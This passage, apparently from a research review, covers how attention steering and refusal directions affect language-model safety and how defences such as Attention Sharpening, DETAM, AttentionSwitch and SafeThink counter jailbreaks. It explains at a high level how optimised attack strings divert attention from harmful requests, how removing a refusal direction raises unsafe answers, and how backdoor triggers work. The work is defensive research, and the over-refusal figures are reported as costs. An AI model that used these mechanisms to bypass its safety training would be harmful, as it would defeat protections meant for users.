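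*Don't Lose Focus* attributes much of steering's damage to reasoning to redirected attention. Its apparent conflict with Cheng and colleagues' result comes from where the vectors are added. *Don't Lose Focus* studies vectors added only to the queries, which can affect the output only by changing attention weights. Cheng and colleagues added their vector to the activations from which a layer computes queries, keys and values, so it could also affect the output in other ways, and these accounted for most of its effect.

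For a steering vector $r$ with strength $\lambda$, the change in one token's attention logit relative to another's is

$$\delta_j-\delta_{j'}=\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{d}}\;r\cdot(k_j-k_{j'})$$

where $k_j$ and $k_{j'}$ are the keys of the two tokens. Suppose that $r=(1,1)$, a number in the question has the key $(0,1)$, and a filler word has the key $(1,1)$. Ignoring $\lambda$ and $\sqrt{d}$, steering adds 1 to the number's logit and 2 to the filler word's. The filler word's weight therefore grows by a factor of about 2.7 relative to the number's.

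The paper's remedy, Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP), removes the part of the vector that causes this shift. In the example, the two keys differ only in their first coordinate, so SKOP would change $r$ to $(0,1)$. Both logits then rise by 1, so the ratio between the weights stays the same.

In a real model, SKOP compares the keys of tokens that normally receive most of a head's attention with the keys of the other tokens. It removes only the main directions in which the two sets of keys differ, and only in the 20% of heads where steering would shift attention most. Attention can still move among the important tokens, which may be why steering keeps most of its intended effect.

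| Llama 3.1 8B | No steering | Query steering | Query steering with SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness score (the aim in one test) | 46.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| GSM8K | 75.2% | 22.5% | 66.6% |
| ARC, science questions | 66.3% | 34.2% | 65.0% |
| Finding facts in 16,000 tokens | 97.8% | 72.6% | 88.2% |

With ordinary query steering, the model sometimes wrote that a problem didn't give the price of a pizza when it did. This looks like a failure to attend to the question, and the recovery under SKOP is good evidence that redirected attention caused much of the damage.

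Both results could hold for a single steering vector, which might affect refusals through the value vectors and harm arithmetic through the attention weights. Repeating the frozen-weight test on arithmetic problems would check this. *Don't Lose Focus* does not measure refusals, so it is unknown whether SKOP could also preserve attention to a refusal rule.

### Refusal in models without attention

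Some language models have no attention. Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model, instead carries information forward in a running summary that it updates with each token. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tested whether such models represent refusal the same way transformers do.

The refusal direction from Llama 3.1 8B was rotated to match the activations of three other models, including RWKV-6, which has no attention, and Zamba2, which combines attention with state-space layers. Each rotation was found by comparing how Llama and the other model represented the same prompts. A rotation can't stretch or reshape a set of activations, so it is unlikely to create a refusal direction where none exists.

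The table shows how often each model gave unsafe answers to harmful requests before and after the rotated direction was removed, with a random direction for comparison.

| Model and place of removal | Unchanged | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6 | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, state-space output | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
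| Zamba2, attention output | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

The result is clearest for Falcon-Mamba, where removing the model's own refusal direction raised unsafe answers to 41.5%, about the same as removing the one from Llama. The evidence from RWKV-6 is weaker because removing a random direction also did a lot of damage.

A model can therefore learn to refuse without attention, and its refusal takes much the same form as a transformer's. Zamba2 does have attention, but removing the refusal direction from its attention output had little effect, perhaps partly because only some of its layers use attention. In transformers, Bosco and Srinivasan also found an equally usable refusal direction in the output of the feed-forward networks, which process each token separately.

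These findings count against any explanation of refusal based on attention weights alone, but attention may still matter in a transformer. Falcon-Mamba uses its running summary to carry information from the request to the reply. A transformer relies on attention for this, so a head that attends too little to the request could fail to pass on what makes it harmful.

### An experiment that would settle the question

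The missing experiment would steer attention to improve reasoning, then measure refusals. Researchers would choose the span and strength using reasoning problems alone, as a developer might, and keep them fixed for the safety tests. They would need a method that edits attention weights, and would have to confirm that the weights changed. Each model would answer the same requests under four conditions:

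- no steering;
- emphasis on the question;
- the same emphasis on the question, with the system prompt's attention mass held at its original level;
- equally strong emphasis on a neutral passage of the same length.

The requests should include openly harmful ones, harmless ones that resemble them, and ones on topics that only the system prompt forbids. They should also include jailbreaks, some of them from attackers that adapt over several turns, because Goyal and Daumé found damage that plain requests didn't reveal. Running every request with and without the operator's rule would separate refusals that depend on the system prompt from those that come from safety training.

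| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Emphasis on the question weakens the operator's rule, and holding the system prompt's mass steady restores it | Dilution of the system prompt |
| Emphasis on the neutral passage reduces refusals just as much | General disturbance of the model |
| Refusals of harmful requests rise, but refusals of lookalikes do not | Better recognition of harm |
| Refusals of both rise equally | A greater inclination to refuse |

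Researchers could also measure how far each condition moves the model's activations along the refusal direction. If refusals changed without a matching movement, the link that Li, Fastowski and colleagues found for activation steering would not hold for attention steering.

The test would need more requests than many existing tests use. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the refusal rate from 90% to 85%, researchers would need about 680 requests per condition, or probably fewer if they compare the same requests across conditions. With 100 requests, they could easily miss a change of that size.

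## Attention measured during jailbreaks, and defences that adjust it

A model may refuse a harmful request sent alone but answer the same request when an attacker surrounds it with other text. Researchers can compare how much attention the request receives in each case. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) found in *Attention Slipping* that the request receives much less attention in successful jailbreaks, and proposed that jailbreaks work by causing this drop. Researchers can test this idea with defences that change attention while the model runs.

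### What happens to the request

Hu and colleagues tested four models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. They measured each head's attention mass on the request just before the model began its reply, then divided the mass during a jailbreak by the mass when the request stood alone. A head that gives the request 0.20 alone and 0.06 in the jailbreak has a ratio of 0.3.

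One attack used an automated search that repeatedly changed a string of text after the request until the model complied. In Gemma 2 9B, the median ratio across heads fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to 0.3 at the end. The added text had a fixed length, so its content caused the drop. Attention on the request also fell in the other three models.

To study other attacks, Hu and colleagues replaced some or all of the added text in finished jailbreak prompts with the letter "x". They tested prompts that wrap the request in a scenario and prompts that start with invented examples of a model complying, as well as the optimised strings. The more of the added text they kept, the more often the attacks succeeded and the less attention the request received.

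Some of that second pattern would probably appear without any jailbreak. A row of x's gives an attention head little to attend to, so replacing it with almost any real text should draw attention away from the request. A useful control would be to surround the request with harmless prose of the same length.

### Why the loss of attention may not cause compliance

The search keeps whatever text makes the model comply, and that text can affect the model in several ways at once. It might change the information that attention heads pass on, with the loss of attention as a by-product. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha similarly found that a steering vector that suppresses refusal worked mostly through value vectors and only slightly through attention weights.

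The measurement also covers only the last position in the prompt and treats all heads alike. Tokens between the request and that position may already carry the information that the request is harmful. A head could then get this information from those tokens while attending very little to the request itself.

Experiments with PASTA suggest that reducing a model's attention to a request is not enough to make it comply. Llama-3-8B still gave no harmful replies when PASTA shifted attention from the request to an instruction to comply. PASTA steers only some heads, so a loss of attention in other heads could still matter.

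Hu and colleagues also examined two existing defences. SmoothLLM runs the model on several randomly altered copies of the prompt and combines the results, while Token Highlighter weakens the tokens that seem most responsible for compliance. At stronger settings, both made attacks succeed less often and restored attention to the request. But both alter the input, which could break a carefully optimised attack string for reasons unrelated to attention, so a better test would leave the prompt unchanged.

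### Attention Sharpening

Attention Sharpening, the defence that Hu and colleagues propose, divides the attention logits of the prompt's tokens by a temperature $T$ below 1. It keeps the prompt's total attention mass, $m$, at its original level. If $L_j$ is the attention logit of prompt token $j$, its new weight is

$$a'_j=m\,\frac{e^{L_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{L_k/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the prompt's tokens. Suppose a prompt has just three tokens: a harmful word, a word from the jailbreak text and a filler word. The table shows what a temperature of 0.4 does when the harmful word has the highest logit, and when the jailbreak word does.

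| Token | Logit | Weight at $T=1$ | Weight at $T=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmful word leads* | | | |
| Harmful word | 2 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Jailbreak word | 1 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Filler | 0 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| *Jailbreak word leads* | | | |
| Jailbreak word | 2 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Harmful word | 1 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Filler | 0 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Sharpening therefore restores attention to the harmful word only in heads where that word already gets the most attention. In other heads, it reduces attention to the word further. Hu and colleagues expect both effects to help. The first should let the model detect the harm and refuse, and the second should leave too little attention on the request for the model to give a relevant harmful answer.

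This makes Attention Sharpening a poor test of their causal claim. If attacks fail because the model has lost track of the request, the defence works by strengthening the effect that supposedly causes jailbreaks. Counting refusals separately from irrelevant replies would show which outcome is more common.

The main test used only attacks that had succeeded against the undefended models, so the starting success rate was 100%. Another test measured how often GPT-4 preferred each model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model on 805 ordinary instructions.

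| Model | Attack success with sharpening | Answers preferred, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 75% | 79.5% → 78.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% | 79.1% → 76.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 86.8% → 84.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28% | 87.1% → 84.4% |

On average, about half of the attacks still worked. Some attacks might have failed on a second attempt even without a defence, because the models' outputs are partly random. Token Highlighter did about as well, with 48% average attack success and almost no loss of quality. SmoothLLM cut attack success to 29%, but GPT-4 preferred the defended models' answers only 66% of the time, compared with 83% for undefended models. The ordinary instructions in this test aren't designed to resemble harmful requests, so it doesn't measure over-refusal.

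Attention Sharpening needs no extra runs of the model, whereas SmoothLLM needed 20 per prompt in these tests. Hu and colleagues compared computing demands by counting runs, not by measuring response times.

They also ran the automated search directly against the defended models, which lets the attacker adapt to the defence. Average attack success was 42% without sharpening, 34% at a temperature of 0.4 and 23% at 0.2. Sharpening helped the weaker models most. Success against Qwen2.5 7B fell from 63% to 11% at the lowest temperature, but against Llama 3.1 8B it fell only from 11% to 9%. The search was the only attack they tested in this way. Lower temperatures also made ordinary answers worse.

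### DETAM

Li, Jiang and Wei (2025), in *DETAM*, intervene more precisely, by raising attention on the harmful request itself.

1. Before deployment, they collect jailbreak prompts that the model refused and others that it answered.
2. For each head, they compare the average attention per token on the request, $A(P)$, with the average on the attack text, $A(T)$:

$$S=\frac{A(P)-A(T)}{A(P)}$$

3. They select heads whose average $S$ differs by more than a threshold between the refused and the answered prompts.
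4. When a new prompt arrives, a language model states the user's underlying intention in a few words, which identifies the tokens to emphasise.
5. DETAM raises attention to those tokens in the selected heads, but only while the model writes about the first five tokens of its reply.

Suppose a head gives each request token attention of 0.02 and each attack token 0.01 when the model refuses, and these values swap when it complies. Then $S$ is 0.5 when the model refuses and −1 when it complies. The difference of 1.5 is far above the threshold of 0.1 that Li, Jiang and Wei use for LLaMA-2.

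Two details of the method are unclear. One passage describes selecting heads with a large negative difference, but the later analysis uses those with a large positive one, which fits the rationale better. The published formula also multiplies entries of the attention mask by 5, which would have no effect in an ordinary mask because the entries for visible tokens are zero. The accompanying text describes multiplying the attention weights and renormalising them, which would raise a request's share of a head's attention from 0.05 to about 0.21.

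The main tests counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no standard refusal phrase.

| Model | Attack types | Attack success, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 5 | 46.0% → 1.2% |
| Vicuna 13B | 5 | 81.8% → 4.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 63.3% → 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 25.0% → 1.7% |

Attack success as scored by a language model judge also fell sharply for the two older models, from 31.8% to 0.8% and from 61.6% to 2.2%. DETAM was less effective on 200 WildJailbreak prompts based on tactics from real conversations. By the refusal-phrase measure, attack success fell from 18.5% to 10% for LLaMA-2 and from 76.5% to 26.5% for Vicuna.

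DETAM leaves the prompt intact and targets the request, so these results are better evidence than Attention Sharpening's that attention affects refusal. They don't prove that a loss of attention caused the original compliance, because extra attention could compensate for some other effect of the attack. Boosting attention to an equally long piece of the attack text in the same heads would also be a useful test. If that restored refusals too, the intervention might work just by disrupting a fragile attack.

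Li, Jiang and Wei also tried DETAM on models with a backdoor, which had been trained to comply whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. With the trigger, one model gave harmful answers 100% of the time and another 46%. DETAM reduced these rates to 8% and 11%, close to the rates without the trigger (5% and 7%). This fits the same explanation, since emphasising the request leaves less attention for the trigger.

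#### The cost in over-refusal

With DETAM, LLaMA-2 refused 66.4% of the 250 harmless XSTest requests, up from 32.0%. Two competing defences did worse, at about 78%. DETAM may emphasise the alarming words in these requests along with everything else.

On OR-Bench-Hard, another set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, refusals fell from 92.3% to 85.7%. LLaMA-2 had already refused nearly all of these prompts, so there was little room for an increase. The share of IFEval prompts for which the model followed every instruction fell from 29.4% to 26.6%.

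DETAM comes close to testing whether emphasising the user's question changes refusals, though the direct experiment is still missing. Emphasising the request greatly increased refusals of jailbreaks, but it also doubled refusals of harmless requests on one of the two tests. A developer trying to improve reasoning would probably steer different heads, and for longer, so the effect on refusals could differ.

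Li, Jiang and Wei also ran the same jailbreaks with a system prompt that called the model either "helpful" or "safe". The five heads most sensitive to jailbreaks attended more to the harmful request under the "safe" prompt. An ordinary safety instruction may therefore help by directing attention to the request as well as by stating a rule.

Finding the intention with a prompt roughly doubles the running time, although a small separate model would need less compute. Li, Jiang and Wei report no test against attackers who know the defence. The step that identifies the intention is a weak point, because a mistake there would make DETAM emphasise the wrong text.

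### AttentionSwitch

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ATTENTIONSWITCH*, leave the attention weights alone and change how much each selected head contributes. If a head's output is $o$, the new output is

$$\hat{o}=5^{\tanh(u)}\,o,\qquad u=\frac{\tilde{q}\cdot w}{\sqrt{d}}+b$$

Here $\tilde{q}$ is the head's rescaled query vector for the current token, and $w$ and $b$ are learned numbers. Since $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, the factor lies between 1/5 and 5. When $u$ is zero, the output doesn't change. Doubling a head's output is equivalent to doubling all its attention weights without renormalising them, so the mix of information stays the same.

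The set of heads is fixed after training, but the factor varies by prompt and by token. Training has three stages and does not change the model's own parameters.

1. The scaling is learned with every head active.
2. Training then chooses 20% of the heads while it continues to adjust their scaling. Random noise in the choice lets it try different combinations.
3. With the final set of heads fixed, training refines their scaling.

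The examples pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless ones with the model's usual answers. Obidov and colleagues used either 30 or 120 examples, half of them with harmful requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, the defence consists of about 26,000 learned numbers.

These are the results after training on 30 examples. The harmful test set had 2,115 prompts from nine categories, six of which did not appear in training. The harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones came from XSTest.

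| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Lookalikes refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.5% → 99.6% | 7.6% → 13.2% | 53.1 → 53.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 61.7% → 92.1% | 18.0% → 17.6% | 49.2 → 49.5 |
| OpenChat 3.5 7B | 43.2% → 91.6% | 4.0% → 4.4% | 63.5 → 64.0 |
| Vicuna 13B | 77.8% → 99.8% | 10.8% → 10.8% | 50.4 → 48.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.8% → 99.9% | 2.8% → 4.4% | 72.2 → 72.7 |

On average, attack success fell from about 29% to 3%, while over-refusal rose only from 8.6% to 10.1%. With 120 examples, attack success fell to about 1%, but over-refusal reached 13.0%. Even this is a much better balance than DETAM's result on XSTest, although the two defences were not tested on the same models.

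Training took about a minute on average with 30 examples and about five minutes with 120. AttentionSwitch slowed generation only slightly, from 197 to 202 milliseconds per sample, because it acts only while the model reads the prompt. Its effect carries over into the reply through the stored keys and values.

Obidov and colleagues then tested two attacks that adapt to the defended models. One used an automated search to optimise text against the model, and the other used a second language model to revise prompts based on the replies. Averaged over both attacks and all five models, the refusal rate was 59% without a defence and 85% with AttentionSwitch. The protection was uneven, with Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate rising only from 71% to 78% against the prompt-revising attack. The defended models in this test were trained on harmful requests without jailbreaks, which may have made them somewhat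 weaker than those in the main test.

The success of AttentionSwitch shows that a jailbroken model still has enough information to refuse, and that changing the contributions of some heads can restore the refusal. AttentionSwitch doesn't directly test the attention-slipping explanation, because it never changes where a head gets its information.

### Are there safety heads?

Both head-based defences depend on finding heads that matter for safety, but the evidence doesn't show that these heads are a small, special set. Li, Jiang and Wei tested one attack that succeeded 96% of the time against Llama 3 8B. DETAM reduced that rate to 4% with heads identified in LLaMA-2, and to 22% with random heads. Emphasising the request in arbitrary heads therefore gave most of the benefit.

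They take the first result as evidence that sensitive heads transfer between related models. But Meta trained Llama 3 separately, and the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no particular reason to expect the fifth head of a layer in one model to do the same job as the fifth head in another. The choice of layers may be what transfers, since the two models have the same number of layers.

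The choice of heads also made a modest difference to AttentionSwitch. Average refusal of harmful prompts was 96.6% with the learned 20% of heads, 94.7% with the same number of heads chosen by the ASGuard defence, and 92.3% with all heads. Scaling only 1% of heads was not enough for this method, giving an average of 81.7% across the different amounts of training data, compared with 98.1% for 20%.

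Adapting the factors to each input mattered more than selecting heads well. When Obidov and colleagues used one fixed factor per head instead, the average refusal rate fell from 96.6% to 82.9%. The same head may need different adjustments for different prompts, which would also explain why a fixed list of "safety heads" is hard to find.

### How these defences differ from emphasising a rule

When someone steers attention towards a written instruction, that person decides what the model should refuse. SpotLight raised refusals on WildJailbreak in this way. The three defences use other methods to select their targets.

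| Method | What determines the target | When it acts | Preparation | Test against attacks on the defended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpotLight with a refusal rule | A person writes and marks the rule | Throughout the prompt and reply | A target mass | Fixed requests only |
| Attention Sharpening | Whichever prompt tokens already lead | Throughout the reply | A temperature for each model | Yes, one attack |
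| DETAM | A language model's guess at the user's intention | First few tokens of the reply | Examples of refused and answered jailbreaks | None reported |
| AttentionSwitch | Training examples | While the model reads the prompt | 30 or 120 labelled examples | Yes, two attacks |

A written rule can forbid topics that safety training allows, and it is easy to read and change. Attention Sharpening and DETAM contain no such rule, so they can do little more than restore refusals that the model already tends to make. AttentionSwitch might learn an operator's rule from examples, but nobody could read that rule from its scaling factors.

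### Early corrections to a chain of reasoning

DETAM's focus on the first few tokens has a parallel in work on reasoning models. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found that correcting the first one to three reasoning steps is usually enough to prevent a harmful answer. Their method, SafeThink, does this by adding text, not by editing attention weights or activations.

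The study covered six models that reason about images and text. Training such models to reason can weaken their safety. Hades, a set of attacks that use images, succeeded 19% of the time against the original Qwen2.5-VL and 69% of the time against R1-Onevision, a version trained to reason.

1. A separate safety model scores each reasoning step as the main model writes it.
2. If the score is too low, SafeThink discards the step and adds the words "Wait, think safely".
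3. The main model then writes a new step, with several attempts if necessary.

SafeThink reduced attack success against R1-Onevision on the Hades benchmark from 69% to less than 6%. On a different benchmark, it reduced attack success against LlamaV-o1 from 63% to 6%. Average accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, stayed at about 63.5%. The average response took 0.1 to 0.6 seconds longer, depending on the model.

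The added words seem to matter. Choosing the safest of 20 new steps generated without those words usually failed, because the models almost never wrote a safe step under attack. Adding "Wait, think again" also failed, so a pause without a mention of safety was not enough. This resembles Dangal and Shakya's argument that a new token can give a model something that extra attention to existing tokens can't. It also fits Xiong and colleagues' finding that the start of a reply strongly influences whether the model refuses.

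A stricter safety threshold added little protection and reduced R1-Onevision's accuracy on MathVista from 65.0% to 61.4%, because the method then interrupted reasoning that was already safe. MathVista doesn't test whether the model refuses more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Ghosal and colleagues chose the added phrase using examples from the same four benchmarks they used to test it, so other kinds of attack might be harder to stop.
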